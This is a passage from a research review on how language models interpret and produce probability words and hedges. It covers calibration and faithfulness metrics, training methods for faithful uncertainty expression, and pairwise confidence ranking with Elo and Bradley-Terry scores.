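| Improbable and probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| Unlikely and likely | 95.7 | 85 |

The percentages someone assigns to "likely" and "unlikely" can add up to less than 100 without contradiction. Someone can use "likely" for about 70% and "unlikely" for about 15%, and call an event at 45% neither, because "unlikely" means more than "not likely". The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, but that rule doesn't apply to the values of these two words.

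Every human sum is below 100, so raising the numbers for both words in a pair brings the total closer to 100. For "unlikely" and "likely", the models' total is 10.7 points higher than people's, or about 5 points per word. This is the same upward shift as before, so the models' higher sums don't show that they are more logical than people.

Mosteller and Youtz found in the human data that adding "very" moves a word about halfway to the nearer end of the scale, so a "likely" of 70 becomes a "very likely" of 85. If both words in a pair move this way, the amount by which their sum falls short of 100 should halve. It falls from 15 to 7 for people but stays at 4.3 for the models. This is only a hint that "very" works differently for models, because halving would lower their shortfall by about two points, and individual models differ by more than that.

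### From a number to a word and back

The upward shift matters to readers if models use the same scale to choose words as to interpret them. For example, if a model uses "unlikely" for a 20% risk of side effects and a patient takes the word to mean 15%, the patient will underestimate the risk even if the model's estimate is accurate.

Petridis and colleagues tested whether models are consistent when they turn probabilities into words and back into numbers. They picked a number at random from 0 to 100 and asked the model for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they asked what number the phrase stood for. If 43 becomes "about even" and "about even" becomes 50, the round-trip error is 7. Each model made 150 round trips.

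A model that uses only a few phrases cannot avoid some error. Suppose it can return only k different numbers, spaced as well as possible. Each number then covers a band of width 100/k, and a random starting number is on average a quarter of that width from the middle of its band, which gives an average error of 25/k. With five numbers, the bands are 20 points wide and the average error is 5. This minimum error is the floor in the table below. A model that always returns 50, whatever the starting number, has an average error of 25.

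| Model | Different numbers returned | Floor | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The floor is at most 3.1 for all 19 models, so a small vocabulary explains little of the difference between them. The rest of the error comes from badly spaced numbers or from a real mismatch between the two directions. The floor is an imperfect correction, because a model that gives the same phrase a different number each time returns more numbers and so gets a lower floor.

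The last three models in the table and Qwen-14B did worse than a constant answer of 50. To test whether their answers still carried some information, the researchers shuffled each model's final numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled pairs had an error as low as the real ones. A model whose answers are spread widely over the scale can do worse than a constant 50 but better than its own shuffled answers, as GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen-14B did. Llama 3 8B's result remained significant under one correction for multiple testing but not under a stricter one. Only Mistral-7B was indistinguishable from chance throughout, although the paper refers to a "small subset" of such models.

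Larger models were generally more consistent. The error was 4.6 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. Given the same number five times, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same phrase, while Gemma 4 8B used about three different ones.

A low error means that a model turns its phrases back into roughly the probabilities they described. People may still read those phrases differently. For example, a model that described 30% as "likely" and turned "likely" back into 30% would have a perfect score. The researchers didn't give people the same test, so it is unclear whether an error of 5 is better or worse than a person's.

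### When the model has its own view of the statement

In normal text, a probability word qualifies a claim, and the model may have its own view of that claim. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether this view affects how a model reads someone else's words. They used sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Nobody can check whether Maria's boss has two pets, so the answer should depend only on the word.

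For statements like this, 94 people gave the numbers they took 14 expressions to mean. The researchers scored each answer by the percentage of people who had given the same one. Always choosing the most common answer would score 27.6. People averaged 17.6, GPT-4 scored 24.4, and seven of the ten models beat the average person. But the most common answers score highest, so a model that always gives them will beat people, whose answers vary.

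The researchers then switched to trivia, using both true and false statements. If Maria says it is "probable" that a certain city is the capital of Peru, her confidence is the same whether or not the city is Lima. The models' agreement with the human readings fell by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 for people. Six of the best models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for the same words when the statement was false. On another 400 statements from school science, nine of the ten models also gave lower numbers for false statements, by 6 to 17 points.

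The effect varied greatly by word. For "possible", the gap between true and false statements was 49.5 points, while for "uncertain" most models had a gap of around 6. The gap for "possible" is probably so large because the word specifies little about how likely a statement is, so the model relies on its own belief about the statement.

A model's own beliefs can also influence how it writes about other people's uncertainty. The researchers gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, in which scientists thought a claim "probable". When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote a headline saying that scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, its headline said that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Both headlines would mislead a reader who wants to know how sure the scientists were, and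 the model's own belief may be mistaken. There is still a case for caution about a false medical claim.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues tested newer ones but left out the statements, so their results don't show whether the problem persists.

### Chinese prompts and samples of data

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared older models' probability estimates for 17 expressions with those of 123 people surveyed. GPT-3.5's estimates differed significantly from people's on 11 expressions and GPT-4's on 12. Both models' estimates were similar to people's for phrases such as "almost certain" and "about even". The prompts gave a sentence such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked for the model's own estimate of the probability, rather than how sure the speaker was, so the model's own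 beliefs could legitimately affect its answer.

The researchers also translated the sentences into Chinese. The effect of language was large for some phrases, though the researchers describe it as minor. The median for "highly likely" changed by 10 points in both models, and the median for "we doubt" changed by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. The translation may explain the changes for "we doubt", since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", which would turn the phrase into a claim that something is probably true.

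Another experiment tested whether GPT-4 could choose probability words that fit data. In one question, it saw the heights of 20 specimens and had to say whether another specimen from the same population was "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" below 99. Twelve of the 20 heights were below 99, which suggests a probability of about 60%.

GPT-4 did better than chance on all four of the researchers' measures of consistency. One measure checked that the chosen word never moved in the wrong direction as the probability rose, and GPT-4 got a near-perfect score only because it gave the same word every time. Its score fell steeply on a stricter version that a constant answer couldn't satisfy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning clearly improved only one of the four scores.

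### How often the answers are right

A probability word can also be assigned a number based on how often the answers containing it are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer questions using uncertainty phrases, then fitted to each phrase the number that best predicted which answers were right. For GPT-4o on science questions, the fitted value was 0.68 for "almost certain", compared with 0.92 in human surveys, and 0.36 for "very likely", compared with 0.85.

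The individual numbers are unreliable. "Likely" had a value of 0, which would literally mean that every answer containing it was wrong. "Can" and "reasonable to assume" had the same value as "very likely". The researchers fitted the numbers to only 300 questions from each set and acknowledge that values for rare phrases are unstable.

There is better evidence that human meanings are a poor guide to a model's accuracy. When Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's phrases on school mathematics problems using the probabilities people assign to them, the AUROC was 0.41, so wrong answers tended to come with more confident wording. With the fitted values, it rose to about 0.6. A model can therefore give a sensible number when asked what "very likely" means and still use the phrase in answers that are often wrong. Testing whether the model chose the phrase because it was unsure would also require a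 measure of its own uncertainty.

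## Whether a model's hedging matches its own uncertainty

Researchers can check a hedge against the facts or against the model's own uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions with "probably", which readers take to mean about 70%. If 70 of the answers are right, the hedge is calibrated. If the model gives the same answer about 70% of the time when asked each question repeatedly, the hedge matches the model's own uncertainty, however many answers are right. Researchers call this match faithful expression.

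A model's hedging can match its own uncertainty even when its answer is wrong. For example, if a model has learned a wrong date and gives it in every sample, stating the date without a hedge accurately reflects the model's confidence.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that developers should aim for faithful expression because models may lack the information to tell their true beliefs from their false ones. They simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71, a typical value in the studies they reviewed. To cut its errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it had to withhold about 28%.

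A model can keep those answers if it hedges them, and to hedge faithfully, it only has to report how uncertain it is. The three researchers would therefore reserve the word "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence. They call errors the model makes when it is actually sure "honest mistakes". Changing the definition doesn't make any answer more accurate, and faithful hedges help a reader only to the extent that the model's uncertainty predicts its errors.

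### Scoring a hedged answer

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the usual measure. It compares two numbers for each assertion in an answer:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to an assertion based only on the answer's wording, which another language model estimates. To measure the answering model's confidence, the researchers sample 20 more answers to the same question and calculate the share that don't contradict the assertion.

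Assertions without any hedge count as fully decisive, and people treated them that way in an experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a trivia game saw how an AI system began its answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements like "I'm certain it's...". When the system hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

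Here is the calculation for an invented answer of three sentences.

| Sentence | Decisiveness | Samples that contradict it | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Suez Canal opened in 1869. | 1.0 | 2 of 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Construction probably took ten years. | 0.7 | 12 of 20 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| It possibly cost 400 million francs. | 0.5 | 6 of 20 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the answer scores 0.8. The first two sentences sound too sure and the third too doubtful, but these errors don't cancel because the formula ignores their direction. The calculation doesn't use the true date, duration or cost.

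Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the scores within each bin, and then average the ten results. Doubtful answers then count as much as confident ones, and a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. A simple average over all the answers would be misleading because it depends on how hard the questions are. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 throughout, so its score equals its confidence. It would average 0.9 on easy questions that it nearly always answers the same way and 0.4 on hard ones, even though it expresses doubt no differently.

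A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence can score well above 0.5 on this binned score, although papers that use it treat 0.5 as the result for any such model. A model that put "possibly" in every sentence, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. Decisiveness chosen at random, with every level from 0 to 1 equally likely, would score 0.67. A score between 0.7 and 0.8 is therefore good evidence of faithful hedging only if the model also varies its wording.

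The five GPT and Gemini models in the 2024 study didn't hedge when simply asked a question, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra scored highest, at 0.70, which is still lower than a model would score by writing "possibly" in every sentence. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and failed to hedge ones that varied.

Zhou and colleagues found the same reluctance to express uncertainty in nine models from 2023. When asked to signal how certain they were, these models used confident phrases more often than doubtful ones, and 47% of the answers with confident phrases were wrong. The researchers traced part of the problem to training on human preferences, in which the people who compared answers were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

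### A private vocabulary

The faithfulness score relies on what words mean to people. A model might use "perhaps" differently, for example for answers that it repeats 90% of the time. The word would then mislead a new reader, but a reader who knew the model's habits could still infer its uncertainty.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models have a private vocabulary of hedges, in which each phrase marks a particular level of confidence. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 sets of questions and told them to hedge according to their uncertainty, with at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence. They then measured sampling consistency for every sentence and averaged it over all the sentences that contained a given phrase, treating sentences without a hedge as a separate category.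 If a model has a private vocabulary, each phrase should have a stable average, and the averages should differ clearly between phrases.

The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Error on the same task | Error on other tasks | Relative spread | Rank consistency | Rank consistency without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
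| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The error columns show how far a phrase's average confidence is from the model's confidence in new sentences with that phrase. Across all 13 models, the typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set and 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different set.

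With Qwen3-32B, the confidence behind the same phrase varied widely by subject. The average for "possibly" was 0.50 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and works, and 0.86 on science exam questions. "Probably" averaged 0.66 on PopQA, lower than "possibly" in science. People also read the same phrase differently in different contexts, so this variation doesn't rule out a private vocabulary. But to translate the phrase into a level of confidence, a reader would need to know how hard the model finds the subject.

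The spread column measures how much the phrases differ on a single set of questions. It is the standard deviation of the phrases' averages divided by the mean of those averages, so a spread of 0.2 around a mean of 0.8 means a standard deviation of 0.16. The values run from 0.08 to 0.29. Liu and Cohan's text gives the lower end as 0.17, which leaves out the three models with the narrowest spread, GPT-5 and both Gemini 3 models.

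Liu and Cohan conclude that the models' confidence barely differs from one phrase to another. They reject the idea that the models were equally sure of everything, because confidence in individual answers ranged from 0 to 1 on most tasks. However, a few doubtful answers are enough to produce that range. If a model repeats nearly all its answers, every phrase will have a high average confidence and the prediction errors will be small, however the model chooses its words. This could explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's low errors and narrow spread.

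Rank consistency is the correlation between the order of a model's phrases on one set of questions and their order on another, so a high value suggests that the model keeps its phrases in order. It was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, it fell for 11 of the 13, from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash.

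A single item that ranks the same on both tests can raise this correlation substantially. Suppose three phrases rank A, B, C on one test and C, A, B on another, which gives a rank correlation of −0.5. Adding unhedged sentences that rank first on both tests raises the correlation to 0.4, although the order of the three phrases is no more stable. Most of the apparent order in the models' vocabulary therefore came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

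The low correlations that remain may make the models look worse than they are. "Probably" and "likely" mean nearly the same thing to people, and for Qwen3-32B their averages never differed by more than 0.05, so small fluctuations can reverse their order. But "possibly" had a lower average than "probably" on all 11 sets of questions. This suggests that the model has a coarse scale with a few levels. Liu and Cohan describe the larger models the same way.

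They also told four of the models that these models had excellent awareness of their own confidence. Earlier work had found that this prompt makes hedges fit human readings better. Here it narrowed the spread between phrases in all four models, from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A model's own way of using hedging phrases could also track how often it is right. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured how often answers with each phrase were right, using seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, and seven sets of questions. When they used these accuracies as confidences for new answers from the same set, the average calibration error was 0.08. On other sets it was 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 they got by asking the models for a number. When they ranked the phrases by accuracy, the average correlation between the rankings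 from different sets was only 0.21. The phrases were therefore unstable guides to accuracy as well, and the accuracy associated with each phrase changed with the difficulty of the questions.

### A phrase as a distribution

All these scores give each phrase a single number, which hides disagreement among readers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) represent a hedged sentence with a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that readers might take the sentence to express. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape. The mean, α/(α + β), is the average reading, and α + β is higher when readers agree more. They estimate the curve by having three small language models, in place of human readers, rate each sentence three times.

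Readers may assign different probabilities to the same sentence, so a calibration measure counts each answer toward every probability they might choose, weighted by the share of readers who would choose it. If the model is calibrated, the weighted share of correct answers at each probability equals that probability.

Suppose half of readers take "likely" to mean 60% and half take it to mean 80%, and 70 of 100 answers that use the word are right. If "likely" is treated as a single value of 70%, the calibration error is zero. With the full distribution of readings, the error is 0.10, because 60% and 80% are each 10 points from the actual accuracy. The distribution-based measure penalises a word that people read in different ways, even if their average reading is correct.

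Yeh and colleagues add a second measure, faithfulness divergence. The name is confusing because the measure compares the wording with whether the answer was right, not with the model's own uncertainty. It treats the beta distribution as a belief, updates it once the answer is known to be right or wrong, and measures how far the belief moves, with more weight where readers agreed. If the average reading is 80% and the answer is wrong, the score is 1.8 when α + β is 10 and 0.9 when it is 1. Lower scores are better, but the researchers warn against using the measure as a training target because it isn't a proper scoring rule.

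### Rewriting the hedge

The same researchers built a system that changes the hedge after the model has answered. It samples 20 answers, groups them by meaning, and takes one from the largest group, whose size gives an initial confidence. A formula fitted to questions with known answers then corrects this confidence towards the actual accuracy. The system looks up the five phrases whose distributions are closest to the corrected one, and another language model rewrites the answer using them.

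They tested the system on five open-weight models and three sets of questions: MMLU (exam questions), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (short factual questions). The table compares the system with asking the model to hedge, using averages over the five models.

| | ECE, original | ECE, asked to hedge | ECE, rewritten | AUROC, original | AUROC, asked to hedge | AUROC, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
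| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Rewriting roughly halved the calibration error, while asking for hedges hardly changed it on two of the three sets. Discrimination improved much less. The correction doesn't change the order of the confidences, and the AUROC of sampling consistency was only about 0.65 on these questions.

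The system can use other estimates of confidence, but two of these made gpt-oss-20b's answers to MMLU questions less faithful. Rewriting the answers based on token probabilities raised the faithfulness divergence from 0.58 to 1.33, and rewriting them based on how sure the original answer sounded raised it to 1.12. Using sampling consistency lowered it slightly, to 0.56.

The evaluation is partly circular, because the same three small models rated the phrases in the system's dictionary and judged the rewritten answers. Their ratings correlate closely with people's on a separate set of sentences, at 0.85, but people didn't judge the rewritten answers.

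### Training models to hedge faithfully

The rewriting system needs an answer key because it is designed to match hedges to accuracy. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) instead trained models, without an answer key, to hedge according to how consistent their own answers were.

Researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how often the other answers contradicted each one. They converted the resulting confidence to a phrase, such as "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% and "certain" for over 90%. Another model rewrote each answer to include its phrase, and the researchers then trained the original model on the rewritten answers. An incorrect answer that appeared in all ten samples was therefore expressed as "certain" in the training data.

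On new PopQA questions, the three small open-weight models scored 0.52 to 0.53 for binned faithfulness before training, or 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to hedge. After training they scored 0.71 to 0.79. A simpler version, which added a sentence such as "It is likely" after the answer, reached 0.59 to 0.73. The improvement carried over to two other sets of trivia questions for the largest model, OLMo 2 13B, which scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

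These scores are close to the 0.75 that a model could get by writing "possibly" every time, but the trained models used the whole range of phrases. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.78, but would have scored about 0.63 if it had assigned its phrases to answers at random in the same proportions. Its choice of phrase was therefore related to how consistent its answers were.

A version that predicted a number instead of a phrase scored slightly higher, at 0.81, but its predictions were mostly in the middle of the scale, where large gaps are less likely. Assigning those numbers at random would still score about 0.70, so the higher score is poor evidence that numbers are easier to learn than words.

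Some of the trained model's hedges are odd as answers. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it replied in one sample that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell had directed it. More than half of its PopQA answers contained the word "impossible". A person who didn't know would say so, but the formula rewards naming an answer and giving it a very low probability.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, separate estimating confidence from putting it into words. They first use reinforcement learning to train a model to give each sentence a confidence score, rewarding scores that match how consistent the model's answers are across repeated samples. They also reward accuracy and calibration, so that neither gets worse as the model becomes more faithful. Another model then turns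 the scores into hedges suited to the reader and the occasion, so the style can be changed without repeating the training.

The main innovation is to have the model also predict how faithful its own scores are. Suppose 75% of the scores in an answer are close enough to the model's consistency, and the model predicted 55%. The squared error is 0.04, which gives a self-assessment score of 0.96. If the answer is more faithful than the average of the other sampled answers, training strengthens it by a factor of 1 + 0.96 = 1.96. With a prediction of 0%, the factor would be 1.44. Among the more faithful answers, the model therefore learns most from those whose faithfulness it predicted accurately.

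This addition improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. The method worked on ten tasks, although it was trained on only one set of questions. Human evaluators preferred its hedges to those of the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average, judging qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Those preferences concern the hedges' style and don't show that the hedges helped readers make better decisions.

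### When consistency is a poor stand-in

The faithfulness scores and both training methods use sampling consistency as a proxy for the model's uncertainty. Consistency has problems even as a working definition, leaving aside whether a model has any inner confidence beyond it.

When a model's uncertainty is measured by sampling its answers, the result depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 84% and 16%. A hedge on the more likely answer that was faithful at the first setting is now too cautious, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

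For longer answers, Liu and Cohan count a sampled answer as half a contradiction if it neither supports nor contradicts a sentence. A detail that appears in only one answer can therefore get a confidence near 0.5 just because the other answers left it out.

Models often repeat the same wrong answer, which is the more serious problem for readers. In tests by Yeh and colleagues, the largest group of matching answers contained an average of 88% of the samples on SQuAD 2.0, but the models were right only 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 81% and 49%. Even perfectly faithful hedging would have sounded far too sure on both sets. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models can be confidently wrong for this reason.

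No wording can then match both the model's consistency and its accuracy. On the scale that Eikema and colleagues used for training, 81% consistency corresponds to "very likely" and 49% accuracy to "possible". Correcting the wording to fit the accuracy requires an answer key, as in the rewriting system, and readers can no longer tell from the corrected hedge how consistently the model gives that answer.

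## Comparing confidence and likelihood

A model that can't reliably express its confidence as a number or word may still be able to make a comparative judgement, which only requires telling which of two answers is less certain. Such judgements can compare the model's confidence in its own answers ("I am surer about Suez than about Panama") or the likelihood of events in the world ("rain in Paris tomorrow is more probable than snow in Oslo").

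Judgements of confidence and likelihood overlap, because "my answer about Suez is right" is also an event, but researchers use them for different purposes. They compare confidence in answers to unrelated questions to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, and they can check the result against an answer key. Some likelihood rankings can be checked without knowing the outcome, because one event can include another. For example, "rain" includes "rain and wind", so ranking "rain and wind" as more likely than "rain" breaks the laws of probability.

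### Turning preferences into scores

*Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) introduced relative confidence estimation. In earlier work, GPT-4 had given a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions from 12 datasets, so its scores couldn't show which of those answers were more likely to be correct.

In the new method, the model first answers every question in a set. The researchers pair each question with up to 15 others, chosen at random, and show the model each pair with its own answers. They ask, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" The model must choose one.

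This produces a list of wins and losses, as in a chess tournament, and the researchers apply rating systems designed for games. In the Elo system, every question starts with a score of 1,000. Before each result counts, a formula gives the chance that the winner would win, based on the current scores of the winner (W) and the loser (L):

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((L − W)/400))

The winner then gains 400 × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number. This version comes from the paper's algorithm. The equation in its main text has the sign reversed, which would make the higher-rated question less likely to win.

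Suppose a model is surer about Suez than Panama, surer about Panama than Kiel, and surer about Suez than Kiel.

| Result | P | Points moved | Suez | Panama | Kiel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suez beats Panama | 0.50 | 200 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Panama beats Kiel | 0.24 | 304 | 1,200 | 1,104 | 696 |
| Suez beats Kiel | 0.95 | 21 | 1,221 | 1,104 | 675 |

Panama's win moves the most points because Panama had the lower score at the time. Finally, the researchers rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest 1, which gives Panama 0.79.

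Elo scores depend on the order in which results arrive, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. If the same three results arrive in the order Panama–Kiel, Suez–Kiel, Suez–Panama, the ranking stays the same but Panama ends up at 0.37.

The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by using all the results at once. Each question has a positive score s, and the chance that question i beats question j is s_i / (s_i + s_j). With scores of 3 and 1, the first question should win 75% of the time. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed results most probable. A question that won every comparison would get an infinite score, so the researchers add a penalty for extreme scores. The formula is equivalent to Elo's, with a gap of 400 Elo points matching a 10 to 1 ratio between scores.

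They also tested TrueSkill, which extends Elo by giving each question a margin of uncertainty that shrinks as results accumulate.

### Do comparisons sort answers better?

Shrivastava and colleagues' main measure is selective-classification AUC. This is a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. Suppose a model gives four answers which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Its accuracy is 100% on the top answer, 100% on the top two, 67% on the top three and 75% on all four, so the AUC is 0.85. It would be 0.94 if the wrong answer came last and 0.48 if it came first.

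The researchers tested five models on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared the method with asking the model directly for a number and with self-consistency. In self-consistency, the model answers each question 15 times, stating its confidence each time, and a formula combines the replies. The AUC figures for comparisons use whichever rating system worked best for each model, while the AUROC figures use TrueSkill.

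| Model | AUC, direct | AUC, self-consistency | AUC, comparisons | AUROC, direct | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.872 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
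| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

On average, comparisons raised AUC by 3.5 percentage points over direct numbers and by 1.7 over self-consistency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, gaining only 1.1 points over direct numbers and doing slightly worse than with self-consistency. The researchers attribute this to its ability to make good direct judgements.

The advantage over direct numbers is clear, but the advantage over self-consistency is fragile, shrinking to 0.9 points when Llama is excluded. AUC also rises with accuracy, and self-consistency can change which answer the model gives, so differences in AUC can reflect better answers as well as better sorting of right answers from wrong ones. On AUROC, which measures only sorting, self-consistency did better for three of the five models.

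Seeing its own answers helps GPT-4o compare its confidence across questions. When it saw only the questions and had to choose the more difficult one, its AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.819. That is still close to the 0.840 it reached when stating its confidence as a number. Much of its ranking therefore reflects how hard a question looks. Asking GPT-4o to reason before choosing lowered its AUC slightly, to 0.868, partly because it invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

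All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer experiments have compared the two formats on related tasks, though not on a model's confidence in its own answers. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked six open-weight models how hard exam questions would be for medical candidates. The models rated questions from 0 to 100 and also compared them in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model converted the comparisons into scores. These scores correlated better with the candidates' actual results than the ratings did in 11 of 12 cases. For the best model, Gemma 4 31B, the correlation was 0.42 with comparisons and 0.35 with ratings on one exam, and 0.44 and 0.41 on the other.

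Most models needed only 10 to 15 comparisons per question to get about 95% of the benefit of 40. More comparisons didn't help a model that judged them poorly. Gemma 3 27B's correlation on one exam stayed at about 0.06 regardless of how many it made.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a larger benefit from direct comparison when GPT-5 judged the quality of chatbot replies. Scoring two replies separately gave them the same score in 59.8% of pairs. Comparing them directly produced a tie in only 3.9%, although the prompt allowed ties. On pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference labels differed, direct comparison picked the better reply 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore detect differences that its coarse scores did not show.

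Comparisons should help less when a model already makes good use of the numerical scale. In Xiong, Walker and Jiang's study, a single rating per question from Claude Opus 5 predicted difficulty about as well as the best combination of comparisons and other signals from the open-weight models. They didn't ask Claude Opus 5 for comparisons, so it is unclear whether comparisons would have improved its predictions.

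### Why a ranking has no level

Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and another gets 10 right, and both rank every right answer above every wrong one. Both rankings are perfect, but the answer ranked 50th is right for the first model and wrong for the second. The comparisons alone don't show where in the ranking the right answers stop.

Rescaled scores can be mistaken for probabilities. The least certain answer always gets 0, even if the model is right on 90% of such answers. In the canal example, Elo gives Panama 0.79 or 0.37, depending on the order of the results, while a full Bradley-Terry fit with the paper's default penalty gives it 0.03. Suez is first and Kiel is last every time. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes that only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, and adding 500 points to every score would change none of the predicted wins.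 Those predictions are about which answer the model will prefer, not whether either answer is right.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) applies Shrivastava and colleagues' method to six models and questions on 37 programming languages. It measures overconfidence by averaging each model's rescaled scores and subtracting the share of right answers. By this measure, weaker models are overconfident and stronger ones may be underconfident. But if each model's rescaled scores average about 0.5, a model that is right 30% of the time will look overconfident and one that is right 80% of the time will look underconfident, however sure either model is. The paper also finds overconfidence in weaker models when they state their confidence directly, and those results don't have this flaw.

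Researchers can use questions with known answers to convert scores from comparisons into probabilities. They could mix 500 of these questions with the new ones, have the model compare its confidence in answers across the whole set, and check what share of its answers to the known questions are right near each score. If 70% of those scoring around 1,150 are right, a new answer with that score gets a confidence of 70%. This works only if the known questions resemble the new ones and the model hasn't memorised their answers.

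The comparisons must also link the known questions to the new ones. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a dataset that compares opposing statements only within the same scenario. This creates many small, weakly connected groups, which makes ranking methods such as Bradley-Terry less useful.

Xiong, Walker and Jiang used this approach to predict the difficulty of exam questions. They put questions of known and unknown difficulty into the same set of comparisons, then used the known ones to learn how scores translate into difficulty. For the remaining questions, adding the comparison scores to simple features such as question length reduced the typical prediction error by 5% on one exam and 12% on the other, though the predictions remained imprecise.

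### Conditions for ordering events

Theorists studied comparisons of how likely events are long before language models existed. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, cite several who considered "more probable than" more basic than numerical probability. One practical reason is that people can make such comparisons directly when they can't give a figure. Their comparisons also seem more stable over time than their point estimates.

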